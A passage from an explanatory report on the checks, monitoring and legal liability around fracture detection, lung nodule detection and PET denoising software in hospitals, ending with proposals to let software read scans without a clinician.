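| Tool | Who acts first on the output | What they can compare it with | Later check | What that check would miss |
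|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture detection | Nurse or doctor in urgent care | The unmarked X-ray and the patient | Radiology report, then recall of the patient | A fracture that the reporting radiologist also overlooks |
| Nodule detection | Radiologist | Earlier scans and the unmarked slices | Review of all slices before signing, then any follow-up CT | A nodule left out of the report, in a patient with no other reason to return |
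| PET denoising | Physician reading the scan | The CT from the same session | The original series, phantom tests and SUV checks | A small lesion erased in one patient, if the original is too noisy to show it |

Fracture detection has the strongest backup check of the three because a second person normally sees every X-ray. Patients with a lung nodule get a follow-up CT only if somebody reported the nodule on the first scan, and often not even then. In the United States, 50–60% of patients with incidental nodules don't get the follow-up that guidelines recommend, according to *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis*. For PET, phantom tests and average SUVs can show that the noise-removal tool works in general, but not that it preserved a particular patient's lesion.

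### Choosing the tool and its patients

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, tells hospitals to have the supplier confirm in writing which patients the maker trained and validated the software for. To illustrate the danger, it describes a hypothetical emergency department that uses AI to move abnormal head scans up the queue. A radiographer notices bleeding on a child's scan but doesn't alert anyone, assuming that the software will. The software isn't meant for children, so the scan waits for hours.

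In the story, the department keeps the tool for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list. This is better than reminding staff, because it works even when they forget. A hospital can do something similar with fracture software by setting PACS to send it only images of the age groups and body parts it covers. Staff still need to know which patients the software covers, or they will mistake the lack of a mark on an unanalysed image for a negative result.

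The American College of Radiology approved guidance on imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting, as announced in its *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026). The draft put to its council, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends that each practice set up a group to choose, test and withdraw AI tools, and that a doctor who wants a particular product take no part in the decision to adopt it.

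The draft recommends limiting the software to licensed physicians who could do the same work without it. This rule suits radiologists looking for lung nodules, but it excludes the nurses who treat many fractures in British urgent care. A hospital that gives these nurses the software needs another way to check their decisions, such as a quick radiology report.

The draft also leaves out AI used in image acquisition or reconstruction. It covers a program that denoises a finished PET image, which counts as postprocessing, but may not cover a similar network that the scanner uses during reconstruction. A PET department should test both, since physicians read the images both produce.

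### Testing on the hospital's own images

A tool that did well in published studies may do worse on local scans. Watanabe and colleagues point out that nodule software validated on thin, standardised screening scans may not perform as well on routine CT, where slices are often thicker and doses vary. The Austrian review *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Frakturerkennung* (2026) notes that test collections often contain a larger share of X-rays with fractures than everyday practice. A fracture marked by the tool is therefore more likely to be real in those tests than in the clinic.

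Hospitals can test AI software in "shadow mode", in which it processes patients' images as they arrive but staff can't see the results. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes such a test at MacKay Memorial Hospital in Taiwan, on 23,251 chest X-rays taken over three months in 2023. The software had a sensitivity of 74.5% and a specificity of 93.3% when judged against the radiologists' final reports.

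Only 24.2% of the positive results were correct, despite a specificity of 93.3%. The percentages imply about 2,000 positive results, of which roughly 1,500 were false, or 16 false alarms a day. The hospital learned this before any false alarm could affect a patient.

The Royal College suggests using shadow mode to calculate an "enhanced detection rate", which is the share of confirmed cases that the software flagged but the report missed. If a hospital has 100 confirmed fractures and the software flagged 4 that the reports missed, the rate is 4%. This is the most that the software's marks could add to those reports, because clinicians may reject some correct marks or drop correct findings of their own.

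The shadow results can also help the hospital choose a threshold, if the maker allows it. Sixteen false rib fractures a day might be acceptable to radiologists who can dismiss most of them quickly, but they could overwhelm a clinic where each one leads to a CT. The American draft recommends that practices agree on acceptable performance before the test, which is wise because people who have already paid for a product can easily talk themselves into accepting a poor result. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends a limited trial before the whole department starts using the tool.

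### When the marks appear, and to whom

A department can set its viewing software to hide the AI tool's marks until the clinician has entered a first impression. Experiments suggest that this prevents only some errors, but it leaves an independent reading for later comparison. Clinicians should also be able to see the tool's limitations. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, a consultation draft, proposes that suppliers attach a statement of the algorithm's limitations to every analytic report.

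It is just as important to decide whether the person doing the later check should see the marks, as a deployment in Milan shows. The Galeazzi-Sant'Ambrogio hospital, which specialises in orthopaedics, has no radiologist in its emergency department at night, so the orthopaedist on duty reads the X-rays. The hospital gave the orthopaedists BoneView in February 2025. A radiologist reviews the night's X-rays the next morning and, if they disagree with the first reading, the two doctors fill in a discrepancy form. The hospital records the case in a register and can call the patient back.

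*Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* compares the five months before BoneView with the five months after:

| | Before | With BoneView |
|---|---|---|
| Patients X-rayed | 13,813 | 14,842 |
| Recalled | 31 (0.22%) | 27 (0.18%) |
| Recalled for a missed fracture | 16 | 13 |
| Treatment changed | 9 | 7 |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Confirming such a small fall in recalls would take about 180,000 patients in each period, or more than five years at the hospital's pace.

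The bigger problem is that the morning radiologist could also see BoneView's marks. If the software misses a fracture and both doctors trust its result, nobody recalls the patient and nothing is entered in the register. A fall in recalls could therefore mean that the orthopaedists missed fewer fractures or that the radiologists caught fewer of their misses. The Milan researchers don't think this undermines their study, because a meta-analysis found that readers with AI detect more fractures overall. That is a fair point about fractures the software marks, but the radiologist's check is largely meant to catch fractures the software misses. The hospital could easily fix this by hiding the marks until the radiologist has reached a conclusion.

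### What a disagreement rate measures

The children's emergency department in Leipzig has a more thorough check, in which at least two paediatric radiologists review every out-of-hours X-ray at a case conference the next day. Deffaa and colleagues report that the radiologists corrected the first reading in 35 of 405 cases without AI software (8.6%) and in 15 of 262 with it (5.7%).

The rate without software in Leipzig is about forty times the recall rate in Milan. The Leipzig patients were all children, whose X-rays are harder to read, and the first readers were junior surgeons instead of experienced orthopaedists. Some of the gap may also come from having two specialists discuss every image. A hospital that records few discrepancies may have excellent clinicians, or it may not be checking thoroughly, so managers shouldn't treat a low number as a success in itself.

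Changes over time in one hospital are more informative, as long as the checking method stays the same. The Royal College gives an example where disagreement between software and radiologists about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. It suggests reviewing the affected cases and watching the tool more closely until the department knows the cause.

Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, found that a nodule tool in clinical use at Massachusetts General Hospital often disagreed with the radiologists' reports. Disagreement could mean missed nodules, false marks or both, so somebody has to work out whether the tool or the radiologist was right.

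A useful monitoring record contains the clinician's first opinion, the software's output and version, the final read, and what later turned out to be true. Busy doctors won't fill that in reliably by hand. In *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Radiology recommends that the institution collect the data, with some automation and dedicated staff, instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer it.

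The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI that automates part of the work. A language model extracts the findings from each radiology report, and the registry compares them with the AI tool's output and with results from other hospitals. The uses it listed in 2026 include neck fractures but do not include limb fractures, lung nodules on CT, or PET noise removal.

### Misses that never enter the record

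Comparing the software's results with clinicians' reports can't reveal an abnormality that both missed. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 fractures, clinicians find 900 without the software, and the software marks 870. The software marks 60 of the 100 fractures that the clinicians miss, so in shadow mode 40 fractures go unnoticed by both. The hospital therefore knows of only 960 fractures and calculates the software's sensitivity as 870 out of 960, or 90.6%, when the true figure is 87%.

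Once clinicians can see the marks, they drop 18 correct findings because the software didn't mark them. Those 18 also disappear from the record, leaving 942 known fractures. The software's apparent sensitivity rises to 870 out of 942, or 92.4%, although the software hasn't changed. Its performance appears better when clinicians trust a missing mark more readily.

To estimate the hidden misses, an expert has to re-read some of the X-rays that both the clinician and the software called negative. Suppose that the 1,000 fractures came from 5,000 examinations, and that both called about 3,660 of these negative. The 58 hidden fractures would be 1.6% of that group, so an expert who re-reads a random 200 would expect to find about three. But finding three in 200 is consistent with about 20 to 160 hidden fractures in the whole group, so this fairly laborious check gives only a rough estimate.

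(Re-reading also can't reveal a fracture that leaves no trace on the X-ray. The Royal College prefers to judge the software by pathology results or what eventually happened to the patient, where the hospital can get them.)

### How big a decline a hospital can notice

Software can get worse without anyone changing it, for example because the hospital starts seeing older patients. Suppose that a small hospital checks 100 confirmed fractures and finds that the software marked 90. The standard error is

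√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. With a standard correction for percentages near 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%.

The next year, the software marks 85 of 100 fractures. The new interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so the true sensitivity may have fallen or still be 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 90% to 85%, the hospital would need about 700 confirmed fractures from before the drop and 700 from after it. A sample of 100 fractures would show a drop to 70%, but probably not a modest decline.

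Hospitals can count marks much more quickly than confirmed fractures, because every examination contributes and nobody has to confirm whether there is a fracture. Counting marks is good for detecting sudden faults but poor for detecting missed fractures. If 200 of every 1,000 patients have a fracture, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would mean only 10 fewer marked patients per 1,000, lowering the share marked from 26% to 25%.

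Small hospitals therefore need other hospitals' data. Under the European recommendations, every hospital using a product could request combined performance figures, and the supplier would present a review roughly every 6 to 12 months. The supplier would also publish the product's baseline accuracy with its margin of error, so that a hospital could tell whether its own result is unusual.

### After an update or a new scanner

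Abrupt changes are easier to detect than gradual ones, if someone is monitoring for them. The Royal College describes a breast screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography machines altered the images. The AI tool's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of the examinations, although nobody had changed the AI. The site had to set a new threshold for the upgraded machines.

In another of the college's cases, the nodule software itself was updated. The department ran the same scans through both versions, which gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. A radiologist comparing this year's scan with last year's could have mistaken a size difference caused by the update for nodule growth.

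Running old scans through both versions of the software is an efficient test because the scans are the same, so any difference in results must come from the software. A hospital could keep a few hundred scans with agreed answers for this. It would still need new images after replacing a scanner, since the old scans can't show how the software handles images from the new machine. For nodules, it should also rerun each patient's earlier scan through the new version before calculating growth.

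Checking and monitoring depend on the department knowing which version of the software it has. Since October 2024, British radiation rules have required an inventory of such software that lists the current version and year of installation.

### When the original PET image doesn't help

According to the European recommendations, checking AI-enhanced images may require additional data, such as images made without AI. Keeping the original series is the obvious way to provide this for PET. It works well in a department that denoises ordinary full-length scans, because the physician can open the original whenever something looks odd.

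Checking the denoised image against the original works much less well where the department bought the denoiser to shorten scans or inject less tracer. At a Luxembourg hospital that did both, Zhang-Yin and colleagues found that physicians could interpret only 65% of the original images they assessed. For the other 35%, physicians can't use the original to tell whether a faint spot is real. The hospital also checked image quality on only 58 scans, too few to reveal a rare error, although it performed more than 2,000 after introducing the software.

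A noisy original PET image still has some use for checking the denoised version. Noise largely averages out over a big region such as the liver, so a physicist can detect a general shift in SUV by comparing the liver average before and after denoising. The same comparison is unreliable for a 6 mm lesion, where it matters most.

The Luxembourg hospital tests its scanner through EARL, the European Association of Nuclear Medicine's accreditation programme, in which departments scan a standard phantom and check that the measured uptake falls within agreed limits. This tests the denoiser only if the department also runs the phantom images through it. Even then, a network trained on patient scans may perform worse on a phantom than on patients.

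The best check is an occasional scan that collects as many counts as the department did before it shortened its scans. The department can then discard some of the data to imitate its usual short scan, denoise the result and compare it with the full image. But in Luxembourg, the shortened scans collect about 44% of the previous counts in the slimmest patients, so a patient given the reduced dose would have to lie still for more than twice as long to make up the difference.

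### Reporting incidents and switching the tool off

The Royal College tells British hospitals to enter AI errors in their own incident system, discuss them at the meetings where radiologists review mistakes, and report adverse incidents, including near misses, to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Hospitals should report independently of the supplier, which has an interest in how an incident is described.

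Under the American draft, practices should decide in advance who may take a tool offline and consider specific "stop rules", particularly for children. A rule might let the radiologist on duty switch off the tool's marks if the share of positive results doubles in a day. Agreeing on this beforehand is much easier than doing so during a busy night.

Tools can also become unavailable when the AI itself is working properly. In Leipzig, disk failures, an accidental server shutdown and firewall problems made the software unavailable on about 16 of the roughly 90 days when it should have been running. Staff could read X-rays without it, but during an outage the screen should show clearly that the software hasn't processed the image.

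A PET department needs a plan for denoiser failure before it lowers the tracer dose. If the denoiser fails during the day, the patients waiting in the preparation rooms have already received the reduced dose, so the department has to scan them for longer and postpone others.

### Does the checking use up the time saved?

Many hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI tools. The Royal College of Radiologists wants a named person in charge, supported by physicists, IT staff and clinicians, but accepts in *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) that the work depends on local expertise and funding. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe a dedicated team at the Mayo Clinic that has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice. Even there, they found few published accounts of monitoring to learn from. In a European survey, only 29% of AI users considered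 themselves familiar with the rules on devices and monitoring.

A serious objection to checking AI tools is that it uses up the time they save. Fujifilm's test readers saved 46 seconds per scan with its nodule software. Suppose a department reads 4,000 such scans a year and saves the same amount on each, for a total of 51 hours. If it re-reads 200 negative scans at 4 minutes each and investigates disagreements on a tenth of all scans at 3 minutes each (both invented figures), checking takes 33 hours, before any meetings or paperwork.

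A department with 1,000 scans saves 13 hours. It still needs to re-read 200 negative scans, which takes 13 hours, because the precision of the estimate depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the department. Reviewing the disagreements brings the checking time to 18 hours, so the department loses 5 hours overall.

The Royal College recommends matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, so that the extra work doesn't cancel out the gains from using AI. This is sensible, but a small hospital that cuts its sample to 50 scans will learn very little from them. It would do better to share the monitoring with other hospitals that use the same product, and the college's register can help it find them. Each hospital would still have to check its own scanners and working practices, because a bad setting at one site may not show up in pooled figures.

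Fracture software may not free up time that hospitals could spend on monitoring it. Children in Leipzig spent about as long in the emergency department with the software as without it, so fewer missed fractures would have to justify paying for the tool and its monitoring. PET denoising does save time. Luxembourg uses it to scan about five more patients a day, or 25 in a working week, and could make one extra-long comparison scan every week by giving up one or two of those extra appointments.

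## Who answers for a missed or false finding

Even a hospital that chooses its software well and monitors it will sometimes send a patient home with an undetected fracture or an unreported cancer. A patient who wants compensation can make two kinds of claim, one about how people acted and one about the software.

Negligence means harming someone by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent professional would have done in the same circumstances. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American and German patients generally have to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The requirements in English law are much the same.

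Product liability covers harm from a defective product. It is a form of strict liability, which means the patient doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. The patient does have to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the injury.

Clinicians answer for how they read the image. The hospital answers for its staff's mistakes and for its own, such as using a tool on children when it doesn't cover them. The maker answers for defects in the software. In the NHS, a patient normally claims against the trust, which pays through a scheme it shares with other trusts. The doctor who signed the report doesn't pay, although a professional regulator can still investigate the doctor.

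More than one person or organisation is often at fault. NHS Resolution's *Clinical negligence claims in Emergency Departments in England* (2022) describes a patient who injured their face, elbow and wrist in a fall. The emergency clinician missed a fracture on the X-rays. The formal report identified it two days later, but the hospital took another five weeks to recall the patient.

### A fracture mark that the clinician dismissed

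Suppose software marks a break in the hip of a 78-year-old woman who has fallen. The doctor dismisses the mark as a false alarm and sends her home, but the hip is broken. The patient has no realistic claim against the software's maker, because the software correctly marked the break.

Her negligence claim depends on whether a competent doctor could have dismissed the mark. Dismissing one isn't careless in itself, since in the earlier example 80 of the 260 marked patients had no fracture. But this doctor would probably have trouble defending the claim even if the hospital had no software. NHS Resolution points out that the Royal College of Emergency Medicine tells doctors to assume an older patient with hip pain after a fall has a fracture until they can show otherwise. If the X-ray doesn't show a suspected hip fracture, NICE recommends an MRI scan, or CT if MRI isn't possible.

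If the software marked a fracture that the radiologist did not report, the patient's case is easier to argue. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the software's findings permanently on the images in PACS, so the patient's lawyer could show the court the box around the fracture. The hospital may share the blame if it never gave staff a protocol for disagreements with the software.

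Accepting a false mark carries less legal risk for the doctor than dismissing a true one. NICE's clinical experts thought it highly unlikely that a false hip fracture would lead to an unnecessary operation, because doctors would usually order CT or MRI first. Competent radiologists routinely report harmless lung nodules, so a patient sent for needless follow-up scans would struggle to prove negligence. A clinician who mainly wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to accept doubtful marks, and patients then get more scans they don't need.

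### A nodule that neither the software nor the radiologist found

Suppose nodule software marks nothing on a chest CT and the radiologist reports clear lungs. A year later the patient has lung cancer, and the nodule is visible on the old scan.

The software's failure to mark a nodule doesn't excuse the radiologist for missing it, because the software's intended use still requires a full reading of the scan. The patient has to show that a competent radiologist would have seen the nodule and that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference. The first is harder to show than it sounds, because a nodule looks much more obvious once everyone knows where it is.

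A claim against the maker is even harder. Every detector misses some nodules, so one miss doesn't make the product defective. The patient would need evidence of a worse fault, such as an update that lowered the software's sensitivity far below what the maker claimed.

Then there is causation, because the maker will argue that the radiologist would have missed the nodule anyway. Automation bias gives the patient an answer. On the figures from Taib's mammogram experiment, readers using the tool missed 61 of every 100 cancers that it had failed to mark, and would have found about 32 of those 61 without it. That is 52%, barely enough to meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". (No court should lean on a small pilot study of mammograms for a chest CT.)

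### What mock jurors decided

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

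The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. The others varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rates. These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with its error rate given | About a third |
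| AI found the bleed | Nearly three quarters |

If the groups were about equal, each had roughly 260 people. At that size, the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, so a miss by the software didn't clearly help the radiologist's defence. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise to nearly 75%, so a correct mark by the software clearly hurt the defence.

The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of the software's negative results that are wrong. In the earlier fracture example it is 20 out of 740, or 2.7%. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect until they see such figures. That explanation makes sense when a radiologist has overruled the software, but here the radiologist had agreed with it. Participants may instead have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if software with a low error rate also missed it. Either way, the figure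 would be useful to a hospital's lawyers, though few hospitals will have measured it.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the same team then tested whether the reading workflow matters. When the AI had detected the abnormality, about three quarters of mock jurors found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, but only about half did if the radiologist had read it twice. This gives departments a legal reason, as well as the clinical ones, to prefer second reading. But AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice also helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

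Mock jurors can't show what a court would do. They read a short summary, while real jurors hear competing experts and have to agree with each other. In England, judges decide these claims without a jury. NHS Resolution reports that only 0.4% of the clinical claims it handles go to trial and that 44% end without compensation.

Experts may not be more forgiving than the public, though. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 248 German physicians and 1,202 American adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after a chemotherapy decision. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, both groups rated rejecting its advice about 0.7 points less reasonable than accepting it, on a seven-point scale. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they rated the two choices about equally reasonable.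 This is only indirect evidence, because choosing a dose is quite different from reading a scan.

None of these results comes from a court judgment about radiology software. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in healthcare. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, part of its review of the law, notes that there are few reported British cases of any kind under the product liability rules.

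### A lesion erased from a PET image

A man treated for cancer has a follow-up PET scan, which the department has shortened because it uses a denoiser. A small lesion in his liver gives off a faint signal. The denoiser removes the signal as noise, and the physician reports no sign of spread. Six months later the lesion is 3 cm across.

The physician signed the report, but any competent physician would have written the same one from that image. On ordinary principles that isn't negligence, unless the CT showed something suspicious or a readable original image was available on the screen. Holding the signer responsible is fair enough for the hip fracture and the lung nodule because both were visible, but the liver lesion was not.

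The hospital shortened the scan, chose the denoiser's strength and decided whether physicians would see the original image. The patient could argue that these decisions were negligent, but the hospital would reply that it used an authorised product as other departments do.

The only remaining defendant is the maker, and product liability fits the facts best. But the patient has to prove that the software erased the lesion, which requires the original data. If the hospital has deleted them, the claim will probably fail.

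Even with the data available, the maker could reasonably argue that the patient's physician would have missed the lesion on the grainy image too, because the physicians in Lausanne found no more lung lesions without denoising than with it when the counts were extremely low. The patient's best answer is that a grainy image would have left the physician unsure, and the physician might then have scanned him again. That may well be true, but the court would have to guess how a physician would have reacted to an image that nobody looked at.

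### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has revised its liability rules partly because such claims are hard to prove. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) classes software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud, and treats the company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer. The 1985 directive it replaces left the status of software uncertain.

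Under the new rules, neither information nor the content of a digital file is a product. Arguing that a PET image is such a file looks like a weak defence for the maker of a denoiser, because the patient's complaint is about the program that altered the image.

The changes to the rules of proof matter most when a denoiser erases a lesion. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that once a patient shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court can presume the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or causation where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the maker then has to show otherwise. A patient could ask for evidence of how much the denoiser changes individual lesions, which the public summary of SubtleHD-PET doesn't include.

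Makers also answer for defects that their updates introduce. Patients have three years to claim, starting when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The final cut-off is normally ten years, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that it rises to 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear.

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as having done so, but Germany had published its new law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will also be able to order evidence from third parties, such as suppliers and the authorities that monitor products on the market.

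The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December. A patient scanned in January 2027 with software that a hospital installed in 2025 will therefore probably have to rely on the old rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns makers that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules.

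National law still governs negligence claims against hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). By October 2026, EU lawmakers were arguing over whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

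The directive won't apply in Great Britain, though Northern Ireland has to adopt it. The Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products under British law too. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

### Where the £1.1 million comes from

NHS Resolution found that 78 successful claims over missed fractures in emergency departments in England cost the NHS about £1.1 million. The incidents happened over three financial years, from 2015/16 to 2017/18, so the cost was about £373,000 a year. Coverage of NICE's fracture guidance, such as pharmaphorum's *AIs can be used for fracture detection, says NICE*, gives the total without the period.

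The exact total was £1,118,972. Patients received £469,611 of this in damages, and the other £649,361 went on legal costs.

Fracture software could not have helped in 28 of the 78 cases, because nobody had taken a suitable X-ray. In 43 others, an emergency clinician misread the X-ray, which is the mistake the software is meant to prevent.

The case for buying the software has to rest on the harm it prevents, though, because avoiding claims is a poor financial argument. English emergency departments recorded about 1.15 million attendances for fractures, dislocations and similar injuries in 2018/19. At NICE's assumed £1 per scan, using the software on one scan per attendance would cost three times as much per year as all 78 claims did. The claims total leaves out patients who never claimed and claims that were still open, which may be more complex and expensive.

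### Blame without control

Clinicians can fairly object that they may be blamed for tools they barely control. The radiologist who signs the report often didn't choose the product, can't inspect its training data and may not be able to change its threshold. NICE's guidance comes with a notice that it does not override professionals' responsibility for their own decisions. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility when AI causes harm, and another 41% wanted radiologists and manufacturers to share it.

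Patients need somebody to hold to account. A patient with a missed wrist fracture shouldn't have to work out which company's network failed, and may not even know that the hospital used one, though NICE's committee thought that hospitals should tell patients. Legal costs matter too. In NHS Resolution's figures, the average successful claim brought the patient £6,021 in damages, and the patient's legal fees alone came to £6,790. A product claim that needed experts on neural networks would cost far more, so few lawyers would take one on for a wrist fracture.

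This is a good argument for giving patients one clear party to claim against, but that party can be the hospital. The NHS already works largely this way, except that the patient still has to prove negligence. If noise removal erases a lesion from a PET scan, that requirement could leave the patient with nothing, while the physician spends months defending a report that nobody could have written differently.

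A hospital could instead agree to compensate patients for proven denoiser errors and recover the money from the maker. Only individuals can claim under the EU directive, so the hospital would need a clause in the purchase contract giving it that right. It should ask for the clause before it buys the software and shortens its scans.

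## Proposals to let software read without a clinician

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that software would do better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years have now passed, and *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55%, to 400.

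The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was bad because training a radiologist takes years and American caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. A country that had followed it would now be in serious trouble.

Hinton's prediction has proved partly right. He said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and software now finds as much as radiologists do on some narrow tasks. But radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, and they can spend more time on this work when software speeds up their reading.

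### The case for leaving some images to software

Britain has too few radiologists for the scans it takes. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall of consultants at 32%. Demand for complex imaging grew by 9% in a year, and the workforce by 4.3%. According to *UK radiology workforce gap widens*, the country lacks more than 2,300 full-time consultants, and the shortfall could reach 40% by 2030. In *We spend millions on NHS outsourcing while cancer patients are stuck waiting*, the college's president, Harden, writes that nearly a million scan results took more than a month last year.

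Software that only assists the radiologist doesn't help much with this, because somebody still has to read every image. Only one in five departments in the census said that AI had reduced their workload. AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* describes a randomised trial of lung screening by Hwang and colleagues, in which radiologists took 187 seconds per scan with software and 172 without it. The difference could be due to chance.

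Most images in a screening programme are also negative. In one Japanese programme, double reading flagged 2,882 of 320,329 chest X-rays (less than 1%) for suspected lung cancer. A radiologist there can work for an hour without seeing anything that needs action.

One argument for letting software read alone is that a clinician may make its results worse. In the Budapest fracture study, BoneView alone found more fractures than radiologists who could consult it. If clinicians often reject the software's correct marks, patients might be better off with its reading alone.

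People who want to act on these arguments have variously proposed that software replace one of two human readers, clear the negative scans so that clinicians read only the rest, or write the report alone.

### Replacing one of two readers

Some screening programmes have two people read each image and seek a further opinion if they disagree. Replacing one of the two readers with software is the mildest proposal because a person still sees every image.

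Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) tested it on the Japanese programme's X-rays in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* The "first reader" is the first of two people, and the second reads every X-ray, whatever the first found. They ran three research models from the company LPIXEL on 1,847 X-rays that double reading had flagged for suspected lung cancer, and treated an expert's second reading as the correct answer. They counted false marks on 5,784 other X-rays from people who stayed free of lung cancer and other chest abnormalities for at least two years.

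| | Suspicious findings detected | False marks per normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 59.3% | 0.002 |
| Software A | 65.8% | 0.081 |
| Software B | 62.5% | 0.065 |
| Software C | 77.3% | 0.147 |

All three models found more than the first readers, who had a median of 10 years' experience. The models had no access to earlier X-rays, which the readers could often consult.

The drawback is that the software would make between 650 and 1,470 false marks on 10,000 normal X-rays, compared with about 20 for the first readers. The second reader would have to dismiss these marks, and the study didn't measure how long that takes. The comparison favors the first readers, though, because all these X-rays had already been judged normal in double reading.

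A bigger limitation is that the test included only the 1,847 findings that the double reading had caught, so nobody knows whether the software would have found abnormalities that both readers missed. Most of the findings were also unconfirmed suspicions. The detection rates therefore can't show how many cancers the programme would find or lose. LPIXEL staff took part in the research.

Breast screening gives a better idea of the effect on workload. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculated what would have happened if software had replaced one of the two people who originally read each mammogram. Human readings before arbitration would have fallen by 46.4%, but disagreements needing a further opinion would have risen by 60.3%, limiting the saving in reading time to 32.1%. One person and the software would have found more cancers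 overall than the two people did, but would have missed 40 that the two people found.

Even a large cut in screen reading may not free many radiologists. A mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds to read, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Norwegian breast radiologists spend much of their day on other work, and replacing one of the two readers with AI had a low to moderate effect on their total workload. When Britain's EDITH trial of AI in breast screening was about to recruit, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed it in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it wouldn't solve the immediate shortage.

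The nearest equivalent for fractures would be to let software replace the radiologist's definitive report, leaving the urgent care clinician as the only human reader. But that clinician may have looked at the software's marks before deciding on treatment, and running the same software again would add nothing because it would give the same answer.

### Clearing the negatives

In lung screening, software could act as a first reader that clears the scans it finds negative, so radiologists never open them.

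Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, applied commercial software to 1,252 first-round scans from a British screening trial. An expert panel classed 65% of the scans as negative, and the software disagreed with the panel less often than the original readers did. The researchers estimate that letting the software clear negative scans could reduce radiologists' reading workload by up to 79%.

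Thirty-one of the participants had lung cancer. The software detected all 31 tumours but classed one as negative because it was under 100 mm³, or about 6 mm across. Lancaster and colleagues conclude that the arrangement doesn't lead to missed cancers. That is too favourable, because no radiologist would have read that scan, although a radiologist following the same size rule would also have called it negative. With only 31 cancers in the study, the share of cancers that the software would clear by mistake could be as high as about one in six.

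A larger comparison comes from the European trial 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN. Radiologists and Coreline's AVIEW software read 3,678 first-round scans independently, and an expert panel decided who was right. *Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025) counted the scans that one of them had wrongly called negative:

| | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
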